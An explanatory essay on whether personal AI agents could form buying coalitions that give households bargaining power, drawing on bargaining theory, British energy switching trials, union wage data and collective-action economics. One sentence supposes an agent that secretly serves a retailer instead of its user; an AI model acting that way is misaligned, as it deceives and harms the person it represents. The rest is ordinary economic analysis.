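# Could personal AI agents form coalitions that restore bargaining power to individuals?

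## What is being proposed, and by whom?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, for example by searching for goods, negotiating prices or paying. Companies have sold such agents to the public since 2025, mostly for shopping. A few lawyers, consumer advocates and engineers have suggested that many personal agents could act together, so that people who now deal with a large firm alone would deal with it as a group. Trade unions have long done this for wages. The new element is that software would do much of the organising, which is usually the main obstacle for scattered customers.

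Suppose ten thousand households in one city buy broadband from the same company at £40 a month. This is a *posted price*, which the seller sets for everyone and does not negotiate. Supplying a line costs the company £25 a month, so it earns £15 a month from each household. One household's agent asks for £5 off. The household is the agent's *principal*, the person or people it acts for, and the firm that built and runs the agent is its *provider*. If only one in ten households leaves when refused, refusing costs the company £1.50 a month on average, while agreeing costs it £5, so the company refuses.

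Now all ten thousand agents make the request as one party under agreed rules. Their principals have become a *coalition*, and the broadband company is its *counterparty*. Size alone does not change the company's answer if still only a tenth of the households would leave, because the company keeps £135,000 a month by refusing and £100,000 by agreeing. If the households bind themselves to leave together unless it agrees, refusing would leave it with nothing from them, so it does better to agree. A promise or threat that its maker cannot profitably drop later is a *commitment*. The households can only make one if they have somewhere tolerable to go, such as a rival network. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if there is no deal, and its *bargaining power*, the ability to move the terms in its own favour, depends largely on how good that option is.

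If the company placates a coalition by cutting the price for the whole city, a household that never joined also gets the £5. This is *free-riding*, benefiting from what a group wins without contributing to the effort, and if enough households wait for others to act, no coalition forms. Successful coalitions also worry competition authorities. *Buyer power* is the ability of one or more buyers to influence a supplier's terms. Its extreme form is *monopsony*, a market in which one buyer, or buyers acting as one, can push the price below the competitive level. The counterpart among sellers is *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between their owners. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, cites experiments in which independent programs arrived at such prices through repeated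 interaction.

### Haggling alone, pooling users, joining forces

Some services already on sale resemble the proposed coalitions but are not coalitions. CarEdge, a car-buying service, sells an agent that haggles for one person. It launched on 17 July 2025. Each agent sets up its own email address and phone number and contacts dealers for its customer. CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, said in Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) that the service had helped over 2,000 paying customers by September. In November 2026, Kern interviewed Shefska for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (2026) about whether dealers should be free to refuse such agents.

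Two thousand agents from one provider are still separate buyers, so if talks with one of them fail, the dealer loses only one sale. Each agent may be better informed and calmer than the person it represents, though. Hadfield and Koh point to an old theme in bargaining theory, that people often do better when they send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are.

A provider can also pool its users. British price-comparison companies do this for household energy, without AI agents, and call it collective switching. MoneySuperMarket's *Super Switch* describes a February 2026 scheme in which customers signed up by email, suppliers competed to offer the group a tariff, and each member then decided whether to accept the winning offer. Uswitch's *The Great Energy Savings Switch FAQs* describes a similar scheme that ran until 16 February.

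Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has tested this kind of pooling. In early 2019, around 90,000 customers who had been on a default tariff for three years or more received letters offering them a tariff that a comparison service had negotiated. About 30% changed their deal, against 4.5% of a control group that got no letter, and the switchers saved £263 on average, according to Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money*. Bargaining power may explain little of this large effect, because the letters also reminded people to act and made switching easy, and anyone leaving a neglected default tariff was likely to save something. An earlier trial supports that reading. Its collective tariff was competitive but not the cheapest on the market, and only half of those who switched chose it (Ofgem, 2018).

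Members of these schemes don't have to switch, either. The organiser can offer suppliers many likely customers but no commitment, which leaves it in the same weak position as the ten thousand households when only a tenth of them would leave.

The more ambitious idea is for independent agents to form a coalition. Households would use agents from several providers, and these agents would have to find one another, settle on a common demand, choose a negotiator and divide the gains. Agreeing on the rules would be harder than in a coalition formed by one provider, which can pool its users and set the rules itself. But no single company would own the group.

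### Where the idea comes from

Negotiating software is about 25 years old. Between 2000 and 2002, the MIT Media Lab ran two projects, Impulse and MARI, in which a shopper set preferences on matters such as price, warranty and the seller's reputation, the system negotiated with sellers, and the shopper confirmed any deal. Gal and Elkin-Koren, law professors at the University of Haifa, mention both projects in *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017) and cite a 2003 article for the idea that software might assemble coalitions of buyers. Their own contribution was to ask how such software would affect markets.

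Gal and Elkin-Koren expected buying groups to form either on a platform that one algorithm operates or through several algorithms joining forces. One result would be what they call "anonymization through aggregation", in which the supplier sees a single virtual buyer and can no longer set prices by what each person would be willing to pay. In their example, a seller charges a professor more than a student for a law book, but cannot tell the two apart when they buy through a group. If the seller then has to lower the price for everyone, both may gain, but Gal and Elkin-Koren accept that some people who now enjoy a low price could lose it.

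The point has more force now than in 2017, because two shoppers may see different prices for the same product online. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy identical groceries through the delivery company Instacart. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) recounts that a dozen eggs from one Washington supermarket was offered at four prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Instacart said that its price tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report. A group that bought at one agreed price would prevent such tests on its members. It would do less to hide who they are, since a grocer needs an address to deliver eggs and a broadband company needs one to connect the line.

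The other result Gal and Elkin-Koren foresaw was buyer power, within the limits antitrust law sets on joint purchasing. They add in a footnote that users must be able to wait until the supplier changes its terms. Someone who needs a connection for work tomorrow cannot wait that long. They also distinguish what a coalition gains from what its members receive. If the algorithm's provider has market power over its own users, it can keep much of the gain, and Gal and Elkin-Koren thought the largest digital platforms would probably try to control these algorithms.

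The accounting and consulting firm BDO has since predicted, in *How Bot-to-Bot Commerce is Rewriting the Rules of Retail*, marketplaces where agents pool consumers' demand before approaching retailers, so that list prices become the starting point for negotiation.

Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* proposes, as a thought experiment, that everyone might have a "personal consumer advocate". Each agent would serve its own user and also protect consumers as a class, by "analyzing patterns across different consumer groups and organizing collective action." The piece does not explain who would call for collective action, what members would owe each other, or what would happen to someone who took a private deal. Since then, the organisation's practical work has concentrated on agents' loyalty to individual users. *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes its work with Stanford's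 Digital Economy Lab to develop agents that put their own user first. Starting with loyalty makes sense, since an agent that secretly serves a retailer would be a poor member of a buying group. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that act for users from agents that act for platforms.

Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has worked on internet standards for many years, argues in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (2026) that the web browser already bargains for all its users at once. Website owners would often like full access to a visitor's computer, but the browser gives sites only a limited set of capabilities, with the same limits for every user. Engineers from many organisations work out those limits in public standards bodies, and because there are several browsers, users can leave one that serves them badly. Nottingham argues that if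 each person had to negotiate with each site, users would tire and give in, and he offers cookie banners as proof.

Unlike browsers, AI agents have no settled role. No standard defines what an agent may do for its user or what a website may expect from it, so in Nottingham's view a person who relies on one has none of the collective leverage that a browser provides. Personal agents are usually promoted for how closely they fit their owners, but a closer fit leaves the owners with less in common to bargain with.

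The browser is an unusual union, though, because it has no voting members and never threatens a strike. Free-riding is rarely a problem, since everyone who uses a browser gets the deal automatically. The trade-off is that a browser can bargain over only a narrow set of terms. It can use code to block a site's access to someone's files, but it cannot refuse to pay £40 for broadband. Nottingham's argument is therefore strongest for terms that software can enforce, such as access to data, and has little bearing on prices or wages. Even on data access, he concedes that browsers have sometimes failed their users, and mentions that Google kept data from Chrome's private browsing mode.

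### Who would bargain, and what there is to restore

Bargaining power can be restored to individuals only if they once had it, and how far they did depends on the role in which they bargain. Candelon, Andres and Manchon name three roles: consumer, worker and citizen. The debate over AI training has added a fourth, the producer of data.

Haggling was common in shops until fixed prices spread with the department stores of the nineteenth century. Shopkeepers had the advantage because they haggled all day and knew what the goods had cost, while customers usually knew neither the cost nor what the last buyer had paid. Fixed prices took away the chance to haggle and gave timid or hurried customers the same terms as everyone else. Both before and after this change, consumers mostly lacked a group to bargain through, and American law did little to supply one. Congress gave most private-sector workers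 a right to bargain collectively in 1935, but Van Loo (2026) shows that New Deal consumer legislation treated a purchase as a matter between one buyer and one seller and ignored third parties who might help the buyer.

Tenants are a partial exception, and are now organising themselves building by building. *Tenant Union Law* (Baltz, 2024) studies ten modern American campaigns in which tenant unions organised rent strikes and made landlords bargain. Philadelphia has gone from about five known tenant unions to more than 20 since the pandemic, according to WHYY's *Philly tenant unions have quadrupled since the pandemic*. A bill in New York would require landlords to negotiate with such unions (The Action Lab, *NYC Tenants, Landlords Would Negotiate Directly If New Bill Passes*, 2026).

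The word "restore" fits workers better. Roughly a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do today, though many people who now work through apps have never had one. Candelon and colleagues report that Oxford researchers analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain and found that real hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after the company introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Drivers see one number per trip, while the company sees both the fare and the driver's pay. Pooling drivers' records could narrow that gap.

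Giving each worker a separate agent might help less than it seems. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of automation, considers this suggestion. If workers can extract a severance payment σ for every task that a firm automates, the firm's saving per task falls from *s* to *s* − σ and it automates less. But part of the harm from automation falls on other firms rather than on the firm's own workers, so their bargaining cannot correct that part, however skilful their agents are. The same objection applies to a coalition confined to one employer.

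*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people whose writing, images and records train AI systems bargain collectively over that use. They would do so through joint ventures that pool data, negotiate licences and block the routes by which developers obtain data without negotiating. One form this could take is a *data cooperative*, an organisation owned by its members that pools their data and negotiates over its use. This bargaining power would be new rather than restored, because these people have never negotiated over the use of their data in AI training. The plan builds on unions, online communities and professional bodies, and does not require personal agents.

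Citizens are the hardest case to fit. They already have votes, parties and pressure groups, so in one sense they hold more collective power than consumers do. But each person usually deals with a tax office or benefits agency alone, and has almost no outside option because there is no rival agency to switch to.

### What exists in late 2026

Agents that negotiate for individual buyers are already on sale, and some companies have pooled their customers for years without agents. General-purpose personal agents are less established. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published *Agentic AI and consumers*, the fullest official survey of the subject in Britain. It wrote that consumers mostly encountered narrow agents, such as shopping tools that search, compare and take simple steps once the user confirms, and it called fully autonomous personal agents highly uncertain.

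The data-protection regulator and others have written about agents. On 30 October 2026, the CMA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents as their use grows.

Trials and disputes so far concern agents that each act for one party. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* describes Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic tested how models trade for individual users. Amazon is suing Perplexity over an agent that shops in Amazon's store for one user at a time.

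No buying group run by independent personal agents appears to be trading, although a small or private one could easily go unnoticed. The nearest public example is *SwarmDeal Autonomous AI Group Buying Agent* (2026), which a team called ArcPay Agents built for a hackathon in January 2026. A user tells SwarmDeal in ordinary language what they want to buy, and it suggests a group purchase and shows how the price would fall as more people joined. SwarmDeal is a demonstration. The team says it "conceptually matches" users with similar interests and "illustrates" the falling price, and there is no sign yet that any supplier has agreed to lower a price.

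## When does bargaining as a group get better terms?

No coalition of personal agents has a trading record yet, so the case for one rests on bargaining theory and on groups that people have organised in other ways. Both suggest that size alone helps little, and that a large group gets better terms mainly when it can refuse a deal and its refusal would leave the other side worse off. A group that cannot refuse may pay as much as a lone buyer, or more.

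### How two sides split a gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gain from a deal. Each side has an outside option, *d*, which is what it gets without a deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two sides get from the deal. When the parties can move money freely between them, each gets its outside option plus half of what the deal adds.

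Suppose a broadband line is worth £55 a month to a household and costs the company £25, so a deal creates £30. If neither side has an alternative, they split this equally and the price is £40. Now a rival offers a slower line that would leave the household £10 better off than having none. A deal with the first company adds only £20 to that, and each side gets half. The household ends up £20 better off in total, so the price falls to £35 even though the household never takes the rival's offer.

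Some economists doubt that an unused option has this effect. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, analysed bargaining as a series of strategic moves and concluded that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would take it. The household already gains £15, so it would not leave for a gain of £10, and the price stays at £40. The rival would have to offer a gain of more than £15 to change the price, and the first company would then only need to match it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the simpler method of treating the outside option as Nash's starting point.

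People may also use their alternatives less than they could when they bargain. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had volunteers bargain over a known sum, with both sides knowing what each would get if they failed to agree. When one of these fallbacks changed, the volunteers responded only about half as much as theory predicted. At that rate, the rival's offer would cut the household's bill by about £2.50 instead of £5.

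### A coalition against a posted price

A lone household rarely gets to negotiate, because it faces a posted price. In a simple example, many buyers each want one unit, their valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the seller has no costs. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of them buy and the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The half who buy value the unit at 0.75 on average and pay 0.5, so buyers together gain 0.125. The other half go without, which wastes 0.125 of value because supplying them would cost nothing.

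Now suppose the buyers form a coalition, and everyone returns to the posted price if talks fail. At that price, the buyers get 0.125 and the seller gets 0.25. A deal that supplied everyone would create 0.5 in total, which is 0.125 more than the two sides get at the posted price. Splitting that gain equally gives the buyers 0.1875 and the seller 0.3125.

Both sides gain because more people get the product, but existing customers may not save anything. For example, they could keep paying 0.5 while each new customer pays half of what the unit is worth to them. The seller would earn the extra 0.0625, and the new customers would keep the other 0.0625. To do this, the coalition would have to know what its members were willing to pay and stop those who pay less from reselling. If the two sides could agree only on one price for everybody, this coalition would gain nothing, because 0.5 is already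 the seller's best single price.

A coalition does better if it can credibly threaten to boycott the seller, which requires some arrangement that holds members to the threat. Both outside options are then zero, so the two sides split the whole 0.5 and get 0.25 each. Compared with the posted price, the buyers' gain doubles and the seller earns the same. If the two sides could agree only on a single price, Nash's rule would set it at 0.25. Buyers would then gain about 0.28, and the seller would earn about 0.19, less than at the posted price. A boycott would leave both sides worse off than the posted price, but buyers would lose only 0.125 while the seller would lose 0.25.

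Binmore and colleagues' objection makes it important whether members keep buying during the talks. Suppose they buy nothing while their agents negotiate but could return to the posted price afterwards. An equal split gives the seller 0.25, no less than it could get by walking away, so on their reasoning the coalition could win 0.25 without threatening a permanent boycott. Members who keep buying throughout the talks put no such pressure on the seller. This makes the tactic hard to use for broadband and energy, which households can hardly go without for a month.

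### When pooling raises the price

Personal agents could also negotiate separately for each buyer. A coalition would then have to get better terms than each agent could get alone, which is harder than improving on a posted price. Chipty and Snyder (1999) showed in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* that a merger between buyers can strengthen or weaken their bargaining position, depending on how the supplier's surplus changes as it serves more buyers.

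To see why, suppose two buyers each value one unit at £10, and each bargain splits the gain equally. When the buyers negotiate separately, both sides of each deal assume that the other deal will go through, so they treat that buyer's unit as the second one made.

Suppose the first unit costs £2 and the second £6. If the buyers negotiate separately, the seller counts £6 as the cost of serving each one, because that is what serving both adds to the cost of serving only the other. The gain from each deal is £4, each side takes £2, and the price is £8. If the buyers negotiate together, the deal covers both units, which are worth £20 and cost £8. The gain is £12, so the buyers keep £6 and pay £14, or £7 each.

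If the costs come in the opposite order, separate buyers do better, because each is treated as the last customer, who adds only £2 to the seller's costs. The gain in each separate deal is then £8 and the price is £6. The joint deal still covers a total cost of £8, so its price is still £7 per buyer.

| Cost of first unit, then second | Price in separate deals | Price in a joint deal |
|---|---|---|
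| £2, then £6 | £8 | £7 |
| £4, then £4 | £7 | £7 |
| £6, then £2 | £6 | £7 |

Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, tested this idea with 72 volunteers at Royal Holloway, University of London. In each round, one seller faced two buyers who each wanted one unit and a third who wanted two. Every unit was worth 100 points to its buyer, and four units always cost the seller 80 points. The buyers made take-it-or-leave-it bids. When each extra unit cost more than the last, the large buyer bid 12% less per unit than the small ones, yet in the later rounds sellers rejected only 10% of large buyers' bids, compared with 40% of small buyers' bids. When each extra unit cost the same as the last or less, large and small buyers bid almost the same per unit.

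The experiment therefore supports the top two rows of the table better than the bottom one. When costs fell, large buyers got neither a discount nor a penalty. This is consistent with the theory, which allows a wide range of prices, including equal ones, when bids are take-it-or-leave-it and costs fall.

Many services households might want to bargain over cost less per customer to provide as they grow, but the bargain depends on the costs a supplier could still avoid if talks failed. A broadband company that has already laid its cables cannot recover that money. If each further line costs it about £25, it belongs in the middle row, and pooling neither helps nor hurts. A company still deciding whether to lay cables is closer to the bottom row.

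High fixed costs can weaken a large buyer in another way. Suppose the first unit costs £14 to produce and the second costs nothing. Separate deals on the earlier pattern would set a price of £5 a unit, leaving the seller £4 short of its costs. Raskovich (2003), in *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Position*, showed that a buyer whose purchase decides whether the supplier produces at all must cover such a shortfall or go without. A coalition large enough to decide whether a service is provided would face the same choice. It might still be worth forming, because a village that signs up together may get a fibre network that no household could have ordered alone.

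Pooling may also do least for the weak negotiators who need it most. Inderst and Montez (2019), in *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*, point out that the larger a buyer is, the more it and its supplier depend on each other. In their model, when suppliers are strong enough in each separate negotiation, the buyer's added dependence outweighs the supplier's, and larger buyers pay more per unit.

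Evidence from American cable television is mixed. Chipty and Snyder used advertising revenue data to estimate how programme suppliers' surplus changed with size, and concluded that cable operators merged for efficiency rather than bargaining power. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimated that large distributors such as Comcast negotiated content fees about 25% lower than smaller ones did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Chipty and Snyder had no data on the prices operators paid, as Normann and colleagues note, and large operators can get discounts for reasons that Chipty and Snyder's model leaves out.

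Some of those reasons would apply to households. One negotiation costs less than ten thousand separate ones, and a supplier may save on advertising and billing if a group signs up at once. Normann and colleagues mention two other possible reasons from the literature. A cautious seller may accept a lower price to avoid losing a large customer, and a large buyer may threaten to supply itself, as a town might by building its own network.

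The benefit of forming a group also depends on what buyers would pay alone. In the bottom row of the table, the joint price of £7 is worse than the £6 each buyer could negotiate alone. But if the seller knew that both buyers valued the unit at £10, it could post a price of £10 and refuse to negotiate. Each buyer would then save £3 by joining a group. If personal agents make individual haggling common, coalitions will have to beat haggled prices, which is harder than beating posted ones.

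### Countervailing power and the ability to refuse

In 1952, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term *countervailing power* for the idea that large buyers can offset the power of large sellers. His examples included retail chains, which could press manufacturers for lower prices, and trade unions.

In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, Ellison and Snyder (2010) tested whether size alone gets buyers lower prices. They compared the wholesale prices that American chain and independent drugstores paid for antibiotics between 1992 and 1996. An antibiotic under patent has one manufacturer, and a pharmacist must fill a customer's prescription, so even a large chain cannot credibly refuse to stock the drug. Once the patent expires and other companies make copies, drugstores have more manufacturers to choose from.

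Drugstore chains got no discount on patented antibiotics. On drugs whose patents had expired, they paid at most about 2% less than independents, and the difference was close to zero when several companies made copies. Ellison and Snyder suggest that competition between those manufacturers may already have pushed prices down to cost, leaving no further discount for large buyers to win. Their comparison counted any firm with four or more shops as a chain, so it could understate the discounts that the very largest buyers got.

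Hospitals did much better than drugstores, paying about 8% less for patented antibiotics, 33% less for branded antibiotics whose patents had expired, and around 15% less for copies. A hospital can draw up a list of approved drugs and have its doctors prescribe from it, so a manufacturer that asks too much may lose the hospital's business to a similar drug. The list probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because hospitals paid less even for copies, and drugstores can also choose freely among manufacturers when several make them. Ellison and Snyder also could not compare the sizes of hospitals and drugstores. Still, they cite a 2008 British inquiry that found a similar pattern in groceries. Large grocers got discounts on own-label goods, for which they could change supplier, but not on manufacturers' brands.

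A group can sometimes create this competition for itself. Ellison and Snyder describe a model by the economist James Dana in which buyers with different tastes commit to buying from a single supplier. Suppose half of a group would pay £6 extra for company A and the other half £6 extra for company B. If they buy separately, each company can charge more to the half that prefers it. If they all buy from whichever company makes the better offer, the group has no overall preference, so either company can win all of its business with a small discount.

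However, half the members may get the company they like less. Hospital patients face the same trade-off when a doctor can prescribe only approved drugs. A coalition of personal agents would likewise have to deny some members their first choice, even though people buy these agents because they follow their wishes.

### What the energy trials measured

The British energy trial of early 2019 was one of five collective switching trials, which together are the closest large-scale test of pooled household buying. All five were randomised, and they involved three energy suppliers and customers who had long been on default tariffs (Ofgem, 2019). The price-comparison service energyhelpline told suppliers about the customers and held an auction with several rounds of bidding. Customers then received three letters over seven weeks, with a personal estimate of their savings, a deadline and a phone number.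 Their current supplier had already passed their details to energyhelpline unless they objected, which hardly anyone did.

In the second and third trials, Ofgem also sent some customers almost the same letters, but with the savings available on the open market instead of the group's exclusive tariff. The table gives the share of customers who chose to switch.

| Trial | Letters with the group tariff | Letters without it | No extra letters |
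|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.9% | not tested | 2.6% |
| Second | 24% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Third | 29.5% | 24.5% | 4.5% |

Most of the increase in switching came from letters that offered no group tariff. In the second trial, these ordinary letters raised switching by 14 percentage points, and the group tariff added another 6.5. In the third, the ordinary letters added 20 points and the group tariff another 5. Even the extra switching under the group tariff may not have been due to a good price, since naming one tariff also spared people from choosing among dozens. The sender made a bigger difference than the tariff. In the first trial, switching fell from 26.9% to 15% when the letters carried Ofgem's name instead of that of the customer's own supplier.

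Ofgem's *Active Choice Collective Switch* (2018) reports that customers who switched in the first trial saved £298 on average and £3.3 million in total. Those figures include whatever they could have saved by switching alone, and customers who moved to other companies' tariffs tended to save more than those who took the group's tariff.

Members made no commitment, so the winning supplier could not count on getting them as customers. About 70% of switchers in the second and third trials took the group tariff. The share was 26% in a smaller trial won by a less familiar company. The trials are good evidence that an intermediary can get passive customers to act, which any coalition would need to do, but they provide little evidence of how good a deal a committed group could get.

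### What unions have won

Trade unions have a longer record and, when they can strike, a better way to refuse an offer. In 2025 the median full-time union member in the United States earned $1,404 a week, about 20% more than the median nonunion worker's $1,174 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The Illinois Economic Policy Institute's *State of the Unions* (2026) cites historical research finding that union households earned 10 to 20% more on average than nonunion households in every year since the 1930s.

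These are raw gaps, and union members differ from other workers in occupation, education and much else. *Union Membership, Coverage, Density, and Employment* (Hirsch and Macpherson, 2025) estimates the premium for private-sector workers outside agriculture before and after adjusting for such differences. In 2024, the raw gap in average hourly pay was 3.8% and the adjusted gap was 14.6%. The adjusted gap is larger because union members have, on balance, characteristics that usually go with lower pay. The official figure is higher than the 3.8% raw gap partly because it includes government workers and uses medians, which a few very high nonunion salaries hardly affect.

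The adjusted union wage premium of about 15% is the best available sign of what a well-organised group can win, but it may not reflect bargaining alone. It could overstate the effect of bargaining if employers who must pay more hire more selectively, or understate it if nonunion employers raise pay to keep unions out. The premium is also an imperfect guide to what consumers could win, because an American employer has a legal duty to bargain with a union its workers have chosen, whereas a shop has no such duty to its customers. Workers also deal with one employer for years, so they have time to organise and much to gain from it.

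### Harms that spread beyond the bargain

Even a strong coalition can bargain only over what it and the other side care about. A deal may push costs onto suppliers or other customers, and it may fail to address a harm to others outside the deal. *The AI Layoff Trap* analyzes one such unaddressed harm, in which firms that replace workers with AI reduce one another's sales.

The model has *N* identical firms. A firm that automates a task saves *s*, the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI. The displaced worker recovers a share *η* of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent a share *λ* of the rest on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore costs the sector *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* in sales. The firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only *ℓ*/*N* and its rivals lose the remainder.

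Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm acting alone automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is smaller, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, with *λ* at 0.5, *η* at 0.3 and *k* at 1. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 (*s*) but reduces the seven firms' combined sales by 0.35 (*ℓ*), of which the automating firm loses only 0.05. Every firm automates 65% of its tasks, though all seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. Workers also lose from the extra automation, so it is not simply a transfer from workers to owners.

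Severance pay makes a firm automate less. On the numbers above, severance of about a third of the wage at every firm would bring automation down to 35%. But nothing in talks over severance would lead to that figure, because workers would be bargaining over their own lost pay and not over the sales that the other six firms lose. Workers who keep their jobs at those firms have no claim to bring.

If four of the seven firms agreed on how much to automate, they would take account of four-sevenths of the lost sales and automate 50% of their tasks, while the other three would still automate 65%. But each of the four would profit by secretly automating more than it had promised. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that only a tax on each automated task, here 0.3 of the wage, would make firms choose the better level.

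The argument holds only if displaced workers end up with less income. If automation moved them into better-paid jobs, *η* would be above 1, each firm's automation would raise its rivals' sales, and firms would automate too little. The case against bargaining is strongest when talks are held with one firm at a time. A union negotiating with all seven firms could in principle demand the same charge per task from each. But it would need to know how much each firm was automating, and a private coalition, unlike a tax authority, usually cannot make firms disclose that.

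## How would agents find members and share the gains?

Most groups that would gain from bargaining together never form. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member gets only a small part of whatever the group wins, so hardly anyone gains enough to justify doing the work for everybody else. The work also grows with the group, because someone has to find, consult and inform more people.

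For the ten thousand broadband households, a £5 monthly cut would be worth £600,000 a year in total, but only £60 to the person who recruited the others. Olson concluded that large groups organise only when they can compel people to join or can offer *selective incentives*, benefits that only members receive. Trade unions have used both, requiring membership in some workplaces and offering members insurance or legal help.

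Personal agents could do most of the recruiting. For very little money, they could find other customers of the same company, work out what their principals care about and draft a common set of terms. But the rest of Olson's argument still applies. Households can still free-ride on a citywide price cut, and an agent that serves its principal well may notice that opportunity sooner than the principal would. Cheap communication also doesn't settle a disagreement between people who want a faster line and people who want a smaller bill.

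### From preferences to a list of members

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep to them, all at very low cost. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because these tasks make buying and selling laborious. The paper discusses agents that trade for separate principals, but a coalition's organisers do much the same work.

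They also have reservations. People overuse an action when it takes almost no effort, as employers have found since AI made it easy to send hundreds of job applications. Suppliers could likewise receive thousands of requests for group quotes from groups that never buy. Firms may respond to better-informed customers by making their prices harder to compare. And a more efficient market doesn't necessarily leave consumers with a larger share of the gains.

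Computer scientists worked out the stages of a buying coalition about 25 years ago. Tsvetovat and Sycara (2000) built a test system in which software agents formed "buying clubs" to get volume discounts. A follow-up paper, *Customer Coalitions in Electronic Markets* (Tsvetovat, Sycara and colleagues, 2001), listed what such a club has to do: negotiate, form the group, choose a leader, collect the money and distribute the goods. The last two steps can cost as much as the discount saves. A club that buys software has almost nothing to distribute, but one that buys a wholesale lot of furniture has to split it up and deliver it.

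Some buying clubs negotiate before they recruit, and others recruit first. If the organiser negotiates first, members know the price when they join, but the supplier has to trust the organiser's guess about how many will. If the group forms first, the supplier can count its customers, but people must join without knowing what they will get. The British energy schemes avoided this second problem by not committing anyone to buy, so the organiser had no firm orders to offer suppliers.

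An agent first has to learn what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues describe a study in which people who do paid tasks on the research site Prolific wrote a few sentences about the tasks they liked. One enjoyed puzzles and refused anything that took over half an hour, paid under $10 an hour or involved recording audio. A language model could use that description to rank tasks and reasonably infer that this person would also dislike recording video.

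Such inference works better when people care about only a few things. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a home seller, who cares mainly about price and speed, with a home buyer, who may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them all. Coalitions should therefore be easiest to form for services like broadband and energy, where a few facts describe what most people want. But households also find these services the hardest to do without during a dispute.

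The most useful information an agent has is the highest price its principal would pay. Sellers want that information too, so members need some assurance that the coordinator won't pass it on. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could commit in advance to rules under which they ask each other sensitive questions but disclose only the answers that matter.

The coordinator also has to know that its members are real people. One person could run a hundred agents to gain votes or to make a group look larger than it is, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. Digital identity documents could prevent this, and so could systems that verify that each account belongs to a different person, such as the World Foundation's iris scans. But these checks work only if many people sign up, and some households may not consider a saving of £5 a month a good enough reason to have their eyes scanned.

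Agents can start early, which gives them a clear advantage over human organisers. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead. An agent that knew when its principal's broadband contract ended could look for other households whose contracts ended in the same month.

### A pledge that binds only if enough people join

Once agents have found likely members, the first household to commit to leaving its supplier could end up leaving alone. An *assurance contract* removes this risk because each pledge takes effect only if a stated number of people pledge. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only when a project reaches its target.

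Agents could handle more detailed pledges than people usually make. Suppose 4,000 agents are told to join any group of at least 3,000 households, and 3,000 more will join only a group of at least 7,000. All 7,000 can join. But if one of the cautious households changes its mind, the other 2,999 drop out, leaving a group of 4,000. A coordinator can instantly find the largest group that meets every member's conditions, but it cannot prevent the group from shrinking like this when a member leaves.

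An assurance contract makes signing safe but gives people little reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the *dominant assurance contract*, in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if the pledges fall short. Suppose a broadband coalition needs 6,000 households. If it succeeds, each household would save £60 a year, from which the organiser takes a £10 fee. If too few sign, the organiser pays £5 to each household that signed. The table shows what one household would gain in a year.

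| Other households that sign | Sign | Stay out, when only members get the low price | Stay out, when everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,999 | £5 | £0 | £0 |
| Exactly 5,999 | £50 | £0 | £0 |
| 6,000 or more | £50 | £0 | £60 |

If only members get the low price, signing is a dominant choice, meaning a household does better by signing whatever the others do. If the company cuts the price for everyone, a household that expects 6,000 others to sign does better by staying out. Setting the target at all ten thousand households would remove this incentive, because the deal would then need every household, but it would also let a single refusal block the deal.

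The organiser takes on a serious risk. If 5,999 households sign, it owes them almost £30,000, whereas one more signature would have brought in £60,000. It also has to keep out anyone who enrols a hundred fake households to collect £500 if the deal fails.

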